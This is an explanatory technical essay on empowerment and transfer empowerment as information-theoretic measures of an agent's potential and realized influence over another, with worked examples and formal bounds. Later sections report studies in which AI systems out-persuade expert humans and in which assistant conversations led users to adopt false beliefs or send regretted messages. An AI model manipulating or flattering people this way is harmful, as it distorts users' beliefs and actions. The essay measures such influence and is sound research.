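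| Quantity | From | To | Meant to secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot empowerment | the robot's actions | the robot's sensors | the robot's self-preservation |
| Human empowerment | the person's actions | the person's sensors | the person's safety and freedom to act |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | the person's actions | the robot's sensors | that the robot stays within the person's reach and responds reliably |

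In each case, the robot chooses its own actions to raise the value. For the last two quantities, the robot computes that value by maximizing over the person's hypothetical actions. It works out what the person could do from each state and then moves to a state where the person could do more.

Salge and Polani illustrate human empowerment with a laser beam that blocks a person's way but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. The robot has an incentive to stand there only when the person is close enough to get past within the time horizon. The person's empowerment is low when the robot is right beside them, because it is in their way.

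Salge and Polani added the third quantity, human-to-robot transfer empowerment, because a robot that follows only the first two may drift away from the person. In their simulation, the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a certain distance. Transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around the person at about that distance. There, the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it or let it run by stepping away, and this choice affects where the robot ends up. Further out, nothing the person does within the horizon affects the robot. In a second simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person, and transfer empowerment is high across the whole area in view. Salge and Polani call this operational proximity, because the person can affect the robot without being near it.

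The ring in the first simulation is also where the robot's own empowerment starts to fall, as the robot loses control over its position to the person. Salge and Polani infer that control over a shared variable is limited, and that a robot with the opposite incentive, to maximize its own transfer empowerment over the person, might take control away from them.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton had used that opposite direction in 2016 for a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game. When the companion's only goal was its own empowerment, it did not follow the player into a narrow corridor, where it would have had fewer moves. It did follow when its goals also included transfer empowerment from companion to player. The researchers called this combination coupled empowerment.

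Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, turned the companion into an enemy by changing one sign. The enemy looks three steps ahead and picks the action with the highest expected value of

$$0.5\,E_{\text{enemy}}-0.5\,E_{\text{player}}+0.1\,E_{\text{enemy}\to\text{player}}.$$

The middle term is positive for a companion. The transfer term is positive for both a companion and an attacker, because each needs to stay where it can affect the player. High transfer empowerment therefore shows that one agent can affect another, whether to help or to harm.

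All of these quantities depend heavily on the horizon. A wounded character that can still walk has lost no empowerment over a three-step horizon, so Guckelsberger and colleagues made actions fail more often as health declined, which made injury reduce empowerment immediately. Salge and Polani consider the horizon a critical limitation of human empowerment. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet, but it would need a far longer one to accept a restriction now in exchange for more freedom later, as people do when they pass environmental laws.

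### When transfer empowerment exceeds empowerment

A's own empowerment and its transfer empowerment over B are based on the same actions and differ only in whether A's or B's sensors register the effects. How the two compare depends on whether A perceives everything that B perceives.

Suppose that B's reading can be computed from A's. Then B's reading holds no information about A's actions that is missing from A's own, and for any distribution of A's actions

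$$I(X^n;Z_B\mid s)\le I(X^n;Z_A\mid s).$$

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It holds in particular for the distribution that maximizes the left side, and the right side can never exceed A's empowerment, so

$$E_{A\to B}(s)\le E_A(s).$$

The inequality still holds if B's copy of A's reading is noisy, provided the noise is independent of A's actions. In the running example, if A senses its own signal perfectly, its empowerment is 1 bit and its transfer empowerment over B is 0.531 bits.

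If A cannot sense B, A's transfer empowerment may exceed its empowerment. For example, if A sends its signal down the wire but perceives neither the signal nor B, its empowerment is 0 and its transfer empowerment is 0.531 bits. In the pushable-box example of Klyubin and colleagues, an agent that doesn't perceive the box has an empowerment of 5.93 bits, but its transfer empowerment over a second agent that perceives both the first agent and the box reaches 7.79 bits near the box.

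Coupled empowerment adds the two quantities together, which can count the same effect twice if both agents sense the same things. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore gave the player and the enemy sensors that don't overlap. For example, each character perceives its own health but not the other's.

An agent with low empowerment can still be harmful. For example, a factory that pollutes a river without monitoring the water may have little empowerment with respect to the river but a great deal of transfer empowerment over the people downstream.

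### The gatekeeper

Transfer empowerment can also miss something important about A's power. Suppose B is in the first of eight rooms, behind a door that A opens or shuts at each step. If the door is shut, B stays where it is. If it is open, B moves to one of the eight rooms at random, possibly the one it is already in.

| | B in room 1 | B in each of the other seven rooms |
|---|---|---|
| A shuts the door | 1 | 0 |
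| A opens the door | 1/8 | 1/8 |

If A opens the door with probability $q$, B leaves room 1 with probability $7q/8$. Which of the other rooms B goes to carries no information about A, so the mutual information depends only on whether B leaves:

$$I(X;Y)=h\!\left(\tfrac{7q}{8}\right)-q\,h\!\left(\tfrac18\right).$$

The mutual information is highest at $q\approx 0.45$, where it is $0.967-0.245\approx 0.72$ bits. It is below 1 bit because B sometimes stays in room 1 even when the door is open.

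With the door open, B can go to any of eight rooms, so its empowerment over its own location is $\log_2 8=3$ bits, and with the door shut it is 0. A decides whether B has all of its options or none, but A's transfer empowerment over B's location is only 0.72 bits. With 1,024 rooms, B's empowerment would be 10 bits or 0, but A's transfer empowerment would be only 0.99 bits, and it could never exceed 1 bit because A has only two actions.

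Both numbers are correct. B's random choice among the rooms is noise in A's channel, because A cannot choose which room B goes to, but B's freedom consists of that same choice. Transfer empowerment measures how precisely A can steer B. For prisons, border controls and account suspensions, it is usually more important to know how much A can take away from B, which is measured by the difference between B's empowerment after each of A's actions. If Salge and Polani's robot followed human empowerment, it would correctly hold the door open.

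### Measures of empowerment under current policies

Some recent work uses "empowerment" for quantities that depend on how agents currently behave, so a reader has to check whether a definition includes a maximum and, if so, what it is taken over.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train a robot to help a person without first working out what the person wants. The robot tries to increase the person's effective empowerment, which is

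$$\mathcal E(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(X_t;S^+\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the person and the robot, $X_t$ is the person's action at step $t$, and $S^+$ is the state a random number of steps later. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The mutual information is calculated under the two current policies. Myers and colleagues state this explicitly, and chose the word "effective" to distinguish their measure from the highest value that some policy could achieve.

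The robot chooses its own policy to maximize this quantity, while the person's policy stays as it is. In the running example, the robot can repair the wire but cannot change how often the person sends a 1. If it makes the wire perfect, the capacity rises from 0.531 bits to 1 bit. For a person who sends a 1 in 2% of cases, the realized value also rises, but only from 0.049 bits to 0.141 bits.

The difference matters more for the gatekeeper. Suppose the robot controls the door and the person, B, has various habits when it is open.

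| What B does when the door is open | B's empowerment | Mutual information of B's choice and B's location |
|---|---|---|
| picks any of the eight rooms equally often | 3 | 3 |
| stays in 90% of cases, otherwise picks one of the other seven | 3 | 0.75 |
| always stays | 3 | 0 |

With the door shut, both values are 0. A robot that maximizes the capacity opens the door for all three people. A robot that maximizes the realized value has no reason to open it for the third person, unless that person starts going out. Myers and colleagues regard their focus on current behaviour as an advantage, because the robot supports what people do rather than everything they might do. This focus also lets the robot learn from observed behaviour alone. But such a robot would not protect a freedom that a person has never used.

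They also describe the mutual information as the distance between the average future and the most distant future that any single action would bring about. This is true at the maximizing distribution, where every action in use leads to a future equally far from the average, but not for policies in general. For example, when A sends a 1 in 2% of cases, the most distant future is 2.35 bits from the average and the mutual information is 0.049 bits.

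Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use nearly the same quantity to assess AI agents that act through text, for example by browsing websites. They take the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state and average it over the states the agent visits under its own policy, without maximizing over policies. The maximization in their method only adjusts the neural networks that estimate the mutual information from the agent's records. For comparison, they separately calculate a true capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in two simple puzzles.

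In one experiment, Song and colleagues removed the instruction that told the agent to reason before each action. The estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid puzzle with movable boxes and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. The rules and available moves stayed the same, and only the agent's use of them changed. This sensitivity suits their purpose, which was to test how well an agent acts, but the lower figures would be badly misleading as a measure of what the agent could do with better instructions.

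These two measures depend on the agent's present policy in a second way. The later state may be many steps away, and the agent follows its policy until then. Even a maximum over the first action would therefore not give the empowerment that Klyubin and colleagues defined, because all the later actions would still follow that policy. For example, if an agent picks up a key but never tries a lock, picking up the key has no effect on where it ends up.

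*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines empowerment in a way that covers both potential and realized influence. Empowerment is the maximum directed information from an agent's actions to its observations, taken over a set of agents, where an agent is in effect a policy. The result is a capacity if the set contains every possible policy, and realized influence if it contains only one, since there is then nothing to maximize. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this difference and credit Capdepuy, who distinguished potential from actual information flow in 2011.

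The choice of set can greatly change the result. For the two agents that copy each other's previous state, the directed information from A to B under A's present policy totals 1 bit, however long the run. If the set contains all of A's possible policies, A can toss a fair coin at every step. B will copy each result, so the total over five steps is 5 bits.

Abel and colleagues' main result concerns a fixed pair of policies. Plasticity is how much an agent's observations influence its actions, and they prove that one side's empowerment equals the other side's plasticity. If the two sides are agents A and B, A's influence on B equals B's responsiveness to A. Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same steps can't add up to more than a fixed limit, so no agent can maximize both. This limit applies to what happens in one run and doesn't constrain potential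 influence in the same way. Each of the two copying agents could send the other 5 bits over five steps if the other kept copying, but they couldn't both do so in the same run.

For a single agent, the measure is 0 whenever the agent follows a fixed, non-random rule, as with the other measures of realized influence. Abel and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the last room, pulling the lever always changes the light. If the set contained only a mouse that pulls the lever by a fixed rule, its empowerment in that room would be 0. The empowerment there would be above 0 if the set contained all possible mice, because some of them would pull the lever at random.

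## How far realized influence falls below potential influence

When both are calculated on the same channel, realized influence cannot exceed potential influence. Let $\pi_0$ be A's current policy and $I_\pi$ the mutual information under a policy $\pi$. The proof takes two lines:

$$C(s)=\max_{\pi} I_\pi(X;Y\mid s)$$

$$\pi_0\text{ is one of the policies }\pi,\text{ so } I_{\pi_0}(X;Y\mid s)\le C(s).$$

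Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same argument for longer interactions. The directed information that a person's behaviour generates is at most the person's empowerment, because that behaviour is one of the inputs the capacity maximizes over. (In their work this is one link in a longer chain of bounds that also involves goals.)

### What has to match

The proof fails if the realized and potential values come from different channels. This happens easily, because one value often comes from records and the other from a model built for another purpose. Each row of this table changes one thing between the two calculations, and in every row the realized value exceeds the supposed maximum. A uses its options equally often in every row except the second.

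| What differs | Realized influence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.531 with the wire working | 0 with the wire cut |
| Horizon | 0.536 over eleven steps, with 2% of 1s | 0.531 over one step |
| Target variable | 2.655 for B's next five states together | 0.531 for the fifth state alone |
| Open or closed loop | 1 if A looks before it acts | 0 if A has to commit first |
| B's policy | 1 if B always follows the signal | 0.531 if B follows it 90% of the time |

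The fourth row uses the exclusive-or example, where a 1 makes B change state. A fair coin sets B's state just before A's signal arrives. An open-loop A must choose its signal before the toss, so it cannot steer B at all. A closed-loop A sees the toss first, so it can pick a target state at random and take B there, and its choice of target carries 1 bit about B's final state.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' definition is the safest for someone who wants an upper bound and isn't sure which version applies. They let each action depend on everything that has happened so far, and they count the whole sequence of later states. Their capacity is at least as large as the open-loop capacity, because a fixed sequence of actions is also a permitted policy, and at least as large as the final-state capacity, because the final state is part of the sequence. It still assumes a particular starting state, horizon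 and policy for the other agent.

Realized influence is often an average over many starting states, and the capacity must then be averaged with the same weights. If the wire works in half of the starting states, A's realized influence can average 0.266 bits. This is more than the capacity in the states where the wire is cut, but no more than the average capacity.

An observed transfer entropy can exceed the bound set by the capacity, because a hidden common cause can raise it. In the example of the cut wire and the bell, the transfer entropy is 0.531 bits and the capacity is 0. The bound holds if the calculation conditions on a past that includes everything affecting both A's choice and B's next state, because observing an action and setting it then give the same probabilities for B.

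Estimates from short records can also violate the bound. Suppose A and B are unconnected and each tosses a fair coin at every step. The true transfer entropy is 0, but over 50 steps the tosses will match slightly more or less than half the time by chance, and the formula counts any such pattern as information. With one step of history, the transfer entropy estimated from 50 steps averages about 0.03 bits, more than half the 0.049 bits that A actually transmits under the 2% policy.

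### The size of the gap

The inequality shows only that there may be a gap between potential and realized influence, but an identity from information theory gives the gap's exact size and splits it into two parts.

The identity uses the divergence between two distributions,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is 0 if $p$ and $q$ are the same and positive otherwise. Let $p_\pi$ be the distribution of B's next state under A's policy $\pi$, and let $q^*$ be its distribution under a policy that reaches the capacity. Mutual information is the average of $\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_\pi(y)}$, and this logarithm can be split by putting $q^*$ in the middle:

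$$\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_\pi(y)}=\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q^*(y)}-\log_2\frac{p_\pi(y)}{q^*(y)}.$$

Write $D_x$ for the divergence of action $x$'s outcomes from $q^*$. Averaging both sides over actions and outcomes gives

$$I_\pi(X;Y\mid s)=\sum_x\pi(x\mid s)\,D_x-D(p_\pi\,\|\,q^*).$$

The information theory notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare call this the golden formula. It holds for any reference distribution in place of $q^*$. Subtracting it from the capacity gives the gap:

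$$C(s)-I_\pi(X;Y\mid s)=\underbrace{D(p_\pi\,\|\,q^*)}_{\text{outcomes}}+\underbrace{\sum_x\pi(x\mid s)\,\big(C(s)-D_x\big)}_{\text{average shortfall of actions}}.$$

The first term measures how far B's current mix of outcomes is from the mix the best policy would produce. The second measures how often A chooses actions too weak to belong in a best policy.

Neither term can be negative. For the second term, this follows from a result in the same notes: $D_x$ is at most $C$ for every action and exactly $C$ for every action that the best policy uses. Shifting a small weight $\varepsilon$ of the best policy onto action $x$ changes the mutual information by about $\varepsilon(D_x-C)$. If $D_x$ were greater than $C$, this shift would increase the mutual information, so the policy would not have been the best. If the best policy already uses $x$, then $D_x$ cannot be less than $C$ either, because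 taking a little weight away from $x$ would increase the mutual information.

A may have several best policies. For example, if two of its signals have identical effects, it can divide their weight between them in any proportion. But the notes prove that all best policies lead to the same $q^*$, so the two terms don't depend on which best policy one picks.

Suppose the running example has a third action, so that A can send a 0, send a 1, or leave B's next state to a fair coin. The capacity is still 0.531 bits, and $q^*$ still gives each state an equal chance. Both signals have $D_x=0.531$ bits and therefore no shortfall. The coin action produces $q^*$, so its $D_x$ is 0 and its shortfall is 0.531 bits.

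| A's policy | Realized influence | Gap from outcomes | Gap from weak actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 0 in 98% of cases, 1 in 2% | 0.049 | 0.482 | 0 |
| 0 half the time, the coin half the time | 0.147 | 0.119 | 0.266 |
| always the coin | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 0 and 1 half the time each | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 0.531, apart from rounding. Realized influence is 0 in both the first and fourth rows, but for opposite reasons. When A always sends 0, it is using a strong action, and the whole gap arises because B nearly always ends up in the same state. When A always chooses the coin, B is equally likely to end up in either state, and the whole gap arises because the action doesn't push B toward either one. Realized influence alone doesn't distinguish these cases, though the difference would probably matter to somebody living next to A.

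The formula measures distance from the best policy's outcomes and contains no information about what B would have done without A. The second term can be read as a measure of restraint in the fourth row, where A leaves B to chance, only because B's undisturbed behaviour here happens to equal $q^*$. Suppose instead that B, when left alone, is in state 0 nine times out of ten. Leaving B alone then has the same effect as sending a 0, so it has no shortfall, and an A that never interferes has its whole gap in the first term.

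The second term can't be negative, so the gap is at least as large as the first term. When $q^*$ is known, for example from a symmetry in the wiring, one can calculate this lower bound without any record of A's actions. So if B spends 88.4% of its time in state 0, A's influence is at least 0.482 bits below capacity.

### Evidence from trials and records

Because realized influence cannot exceed potential influence, measuring the information that reaches B while A follows a given policy gives a lower bound on A's potential influence, provided that the conditions match and the measurement is sound. A lower result in a later trial does not reduce that bound, and may only mean that the policy was a poor choice.

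It is better to combine trials than to keep the highest result. Suppose A always sends 0 for a week and always sends 1 for the next. Realized influence is 0 in both weeks. But the first week reveals one row of the channel and the second week reveals the other, and the two rows together give a capacity of 0.531 bits. (This assumes that B did not change its own policy in between.)

Upper bounds need much more. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a second expression for the capacity:

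$$C(s)=\min_{q}\,\max_x\,D\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s)\,\|\,q\big).$$

For any distribution $q$ one cares to choose, the largest divergence of any action from $q$ is an upper bound on the capacity. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm therefore gives a bound on each side at every round. The average of the values $d(x)$ that it calculates is a lower bound, and the largest of them is an upper bound. In the running example with two signals, starting from A's 2% policy, the bounds close in on the capacity like this:

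| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.049 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.514 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.529 | 0.60 |
| limit | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The lower bound uses only actions that A takes, while the upper bound uses the largest divergence among all actions, including those A has never taken. The upper bound therefore can't be computed if even one row is missing.

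Suppose A has three actions, 0, 1 and the coin, but has only ever used 0 and the coin, half the time each. Its realized influence is 0.147 bits. The records show the rows for those two actions, and the best possible use of them would give 0.148 bits, so A seems to be doing nearly all it can. But A's capacity also depends on the missing row, the effect of a 1, which nobody has seen.

| What a 1 would do to B | Capacity |
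|---|---|
| the same as a 0 | 0.148 |
| put B in state 1 nine times out of ten | 0.531 |
| always put B in state 1 | 0.763 |

The same records fit all three rows and any value in between. The last row is the worst case, so 0.763 bits is an upper bound if A has exactly one untried action. But this bound comes from a very crude model of that action, and more records of A's usual behaviour would not reduce it. If A had two untried actions, one that always put B in state 0 and one that always put B in state 1, the capacity would be 1 bit.

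Some upper limits on influence follow from the description of the problem. B has only two states, so no channel into B's next state can carry more than 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a similar limit of $T\log_2|\mathcal A|$ bits for $T$ steps with $|\mathcal A|$ actions at each. These limits are far too high to be useful for anything as rich as a conversation, where a 100-word reply chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows more than 1,300 bits.

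### Two studies of AI influence on people

Two recent studies of conversational AI show the difference between trying a policy and recording one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) told AI systems to persuade people and measured the effect in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. They randomly assigned each person to an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about something neutral, without telling them which they had. In the first three experiments, the topic was one of ten positions on British policy, and each person rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

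Across the first two experiments, the AI systems raised agreement by 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. Debaters who had competed at world championship level were 6.0 points less effective than AI, and 4.1 points less effective after the researchers had coached them with a tool for practising against AI. In the third experiment, professional canvassers were 5.9 points less effective than AI. In the fourth, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for years.

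The researchers set the persuader's behaviour and assigned people at random, so these are effects of intervention, and each is a lower bound on how much a text conversation can influence people like these. Such a bound can be far below the maximum. The AI systems did much better than the human debaters, whose performance might reasonably have seemed close to the most a stranger could achieve by typing, since the debaters were skilled and prepared and stood to win prizes of £1,000.

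There is no reason to think that the AI's 13.9 points are the ceiling either. Hackenburg and colleagues gave every model in the first three experiments the same strategy, supplying a lot of information, because earlier work had found it the most effective for changing attitudes. Nobody knows how well the untried strategies would do. That earlier work, which had nearly 77,000 participants, also found that further training could make very small, freely available models as persuasive as huge commercial ones, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. Testing such a small model before the training would have given a valid lower bound, but it would have badly understated how persuasive somebody could make the model.

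In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues changed only the AI's policy. They held it to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed, so it sent about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once. It became 4.2 points less persuasive, which put it level with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the researchers think this drop explains most of the lost persuasiveness. So the debaters may have been close to as persuasive as someone typing at human speed can be, although this too is a guess from a handful of policies.

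The horizon matters here, as it does in the formulas, because a lower bound on influence at the end of a conversation is not a lower bound for the following year. When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months.

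None of these figures is a capacity in bits. The 13.9-point shift is the average movement of many people in one direction. A capacity would measure how many different outcomes the AI could reliably bring about in a given person, including those it could reach by arguing the opposite side. Converting the shift to bits would require the full distribution of attitudes after each kind of conversation. As a rough illustration, suppose those attitudes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, after adjusting for people's earlier attitudes. An AI that chose between the persuasive and the neutral conversation by tossing a coin would then transmit about 0.08 bits per person, even though a shift of that size would decide many elections.

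In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, in which nobody was told to persuade. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values. Since a transcript seldom shows what someone values, they mainly rated each conversation's potential for such harm, from none to severe, and looked separately for signs that it had occurred. Other Claude models did the rating, and on a test set over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's.

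| | Severe potential | Actualized |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |
| Distorted value judgments | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |

In about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%), users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and sometimes acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In cases of distorted action, users typically sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. Dividing the second column by the first doesn't give the rate at which potential becomes actual, because Sharma and colleagues looked for actual harm in conversations with moderate potential as well as severe.

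They consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. The bound applies to how often harm happens under Claude's present behaviour, not to what Claude could do. As a measure of Claude's influence, the count could also be too high, because users often arrived with a suspicion and asked for confirmation. A belief they already held may have led both to Claude's agreement and to what they did next, which is hard to rule out without an experiment.

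The word "potential" also means something different here from potential influence. Sharma and colleagues explain it with the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their own health. This creates a potential for disempowerment however well the doctor behaves, which sounds like a capacity. But the ratings depend on what Claude said. A conversation is rated as having no potential for distorted beliefs if Claude gave accurate information and corrected misunderstandings, even if the user would have believed anything. The rating doesn't depend on the maximum influence Claude could have had by saying something else, so both columns of the table describe realized behaviour, and neither is in bits.

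Sharma and colleagues separately rated how far users treated Claude as an authority, in extreme cases calling it "Master" and asking permission for everyday decisions. This rating is closer to a measure of potential influence, because it describes how a person would respond to whatever Claude said, true or false. Actual harm was more common in conversations with more of this deference. An assistant has as much potential influence over a deferential user if it is truthful as if it flatters, but only the flattery is likely to show up in the harm figures.

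In one experiment they also wrote 360 prompts meant to invite a disempowering answer, drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared ways of choosing among them. One method chose a disempowering reply whenever there was one. Another used a standard preference model, a program that scores replies during training, and changed the share of disempowering replies little. Picking the worst of 32 replies is a small step from recording what one policy does towards maximizing over policies. It covers only replies that the model already gives fairly often, and the grader judged the text of each reply without any person having read it.

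## Which policies the maximum should range over

In the definition of Abel and colleagues, realized influence and capacity differ only in the set of policies that the maximum ranges over. Choose a set $\Pi$ of policies and take the largest influence that any policy in the set produces:

$$F_\Pi(s)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi} I_\pi(X;Y\mid s).$$

The maximum can also range over many sets between the current policy alone and every possible policy, such as all policies that send a 1 in at most a certain share of cases. In the running example, the mutual information rises with the share of 1s until A sends each signal half the time, so the best policy sends 1s as often as the limit allows, up to half the time.

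| Largest share of 1s allowed | Largest influence |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 2% | 0.049 |
| 10% | 0.211 |
| 25% | 0.412 |
| 50% or more | 0.531 |

As with extra actions, adding policies can't lower the maximum. Abel and colleagues write even the original definition of empowerment as a maximum over a set of agents, in this case only open-loop ones. So anyone who wants to state what A could do to B has to decide which policies A could adopt.

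The set also needs to allow mixtures of policies. Suppose it contains only "always 0" and "always 1". Neither policy varies, so each gives a mutual information of 0 and the maximum is 0, even though A can change B's prospects greatly by switching between them. If A may also choose between them by tossing a coin at the start, the maximum is 0.531 bits.

People with goals produce such mixtures without choosing at random. In the model of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the person may follow a fixed rule for each goal, and the variation comes from not knowing which goal the person has. They generated 50,000 random one-step channels with eight actions and five outcomes. Each outcome was equally likely to be the person's goal, and the person always took the best action for it. Realized influence averaged 0.497 bits, or 85% of the average capacity of 0.585 bits. The share would probably be lower in most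 real settings, where many of the outcomes a person could bring about are ones nobody wants.

### Fixed reference distributions

One can fix the weights of the actions in advance instead of searching for the best policy. Philosophers of biology have done this to compare causes. In 2007, Kenneth Waters distinguished causes that actually make a difference in a population from causes that only could. If every cell in a population has the same enzyme for copying DNA into RNA, that enzyme explains none of the differences between the cells' RNA, although the cells would make no RNA without it. In *Measuring causal specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) made this kind of comparison calculable by using the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the resulting effect. This quantity isn't well defined until someone chooses a distribution for the cause. The distribution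 found in the population gives the difference the cause actually makes, and an even spread over its possible values gives one measure of the difference it could make.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel's effective information also uses an even spread. It is the mutual information between a system's present and next states when an experimenter puts the system into each possible state equally often.

An even spread over actions can miss most of an agent's influence, as in the earlier example of an agent with 100 actions, and the amount it measures depends on how one lists the actions. Suppose A has ten buttons, nine of which turn B's lamp off while the tenth turns it on. If A presses all ten equally often, the lamp is on a tenth of the time and the mutual information is $h(0.1)=0.469$ bits. The capacity is 1 bit, which A reaches by pressing the tenth button half the time. Adding more buttons that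 turn the lamp off lowers the mutual information under an even spread but leaves the capacity at 1 bit.

| Buttons that turn the lamp off | Equal weights | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.469 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.081 | 1 |

Each useless extra button makes A seem less influential. A also exceeds its supposed potential whenever it presses the tenth button more than one time in ten but less than nine times in ten, so a value calculated with equal weights isn't an upper bound on A's realized influence. It is still a valid lower bound on the capacity. Hoel has pointed out that a coarser description of a system can raise its effective information. For example, if we describe A's actions as "off" and "on", equal weights give 1 bit. But to choose that description, we must already know which buttons do the same thing.

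John Banzhaf's 1965 index of voting power gives equal weight to every combination of the other voters' votes and measures the share of combinations in which one's own vote decides the outcome. In a committee of three that decides by majority, the other two members disagree in two of the four combinations, so each member has an index of 0.5. The decision then matches a given member's vote 75% of the time, and the capacity from that vote to the decision is $1-h(0.25)=0.189$ bits. If we calculate the capacity separately for each combination of the other votes, it is 1 bit when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so the average is 0.5 bits, the same number as the index. Equal weights are harmless for the member's own two options here, but they are a strong assumption about the colleagues, since a member whose two colleagues always vote together never decides the outcome.

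### Whether A has any influence at all

To decide only whether influence is possible, the exact probabilities of the actions don't matter, as long as every action has some chance. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) prove this in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* for robots that need to recognize when they can affect an object. A robot arm can't move a cup that is out of reach, so most of its early movements teach it little about cups.

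The proof uses the fact that mutual information is 0 only if all the actions in use have the same distribution of outcomes. If it is above 0 under any policy, then at least two actions have different distributions, so it is above 0 under every policy that uses all the actions. A value of 0 under such a policy therefore means that it is 0 under every policy. In the running example, mutual information is enough to show that A has influence over B if A sends a 1 in 2% of cases, but if A always sends 0, it is 0 whether or not A has influence.

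Seitzer and colleagues chose equal weights, which they note gives a lower bound on one-step empowerment. They trained a neural network to predict where the object would be after each action, with a margin of error, and then compared its predictions for a random sample of actions. In a test with a simulated arm that picks up and places an object, this method scored 0.97 at separating states with influence from those without (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A rule based only on whether the arm and the object were touching scored 0.79. The correct answers in this test came from an approximate rule about how far the arm can move in one step, so a perfect score would not have meant perfect detection.

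They also describe an odd consequence of the definition. If the arm is next to the object and moves away, its action counts as a cause of the object's staying put, because another action would have moved it. So the method can identify states in which the agent has influence, but it can't pick out individual actions as causes.

In practice the weights matter a little even here, because a network's estimate is almost never exactly 0 and someone has to set a threshold below which it counts as 0. If 999 buttons turned the lamp off and one turned it on, A could control the lamp completely, but equal weights would give only 0.011 bits, which is easy to mistake for estimation error.

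### What A can afford

Many actions are possible but expensive. Let $c(x)$ be the cost of action $x$ and $b$ the most that A can spend per step on average. The capacity under this cost limit is

$$C(b)=\max_{\pi:\ \sum_x \pi(x\mid s)\,c(x)\,\le\, b} I_\pi(X;Y\mid s).$$

If sending a 1 uses one unit of a resource and sending a 0 uses none, an average limit of 0.02 units per case lets A send a 1 in at most 2% of cases. The capacity under this limit is 0.049 bits, which is also A's realized influence under the policy it has followed throughout the running example. A's records would be the same whether it sent few 1s out of habit or because of the limit, but only in the first case could it raise its influence to 0.531 bits by changing its policy.

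A has the most influence per 1 sent when the limit on how often it can send 1s is tight. When it sends 1s in 2% of steps, it gets about 2.4 bits for each 1, compared with about 1.1 bits when it sends them half the time. The limit applies only to the average, so A can save its 1s for the steps where they would do B the most good or harm.

When actions can have any strength, a cost limit is necessary to get a finite answer at all. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a standard model in which an agent's actions are numbers, their effects are proportional to them, and random noise blurs the result. Without a limit, the agent could always push hard enough to drown out the noise, and its capacity would be infinite. The usual limit is on $P$, the average squared strength of the actions. If the effect has the same size as the action and the noise has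 variance $N$, the capacity is

$$C=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right).$$

With $N=1$, it takes $P=3$ to reach 1 bit, $P=15$ to reach 2 bits and $P=63$ to reach 3 bits. If the agent can push in several directions, a method called water-filling allocates the budget first to the directions where a push stands out most clearly from the noise.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1962 that any statement of A's power over B is incomplete unless it includes what A must give up to use that power. He reasoned that people ask about power largely to learn what choices A has, and a decision-maker needs to know what an option requires as well as what it achieves. If each 1 cost one A a penny and another A a year's wages, the two channels would have the same capacity, but hardly anyone would call the two agents equally powerful. Harsanyi proposed a schedule of how much power A would get for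 each amount of money, time or popularity it spent, much like a production function, which gives the amount a factory can make from given materials. The values of $C(b)$ for different budgets are a schedule of this kind, in bits.

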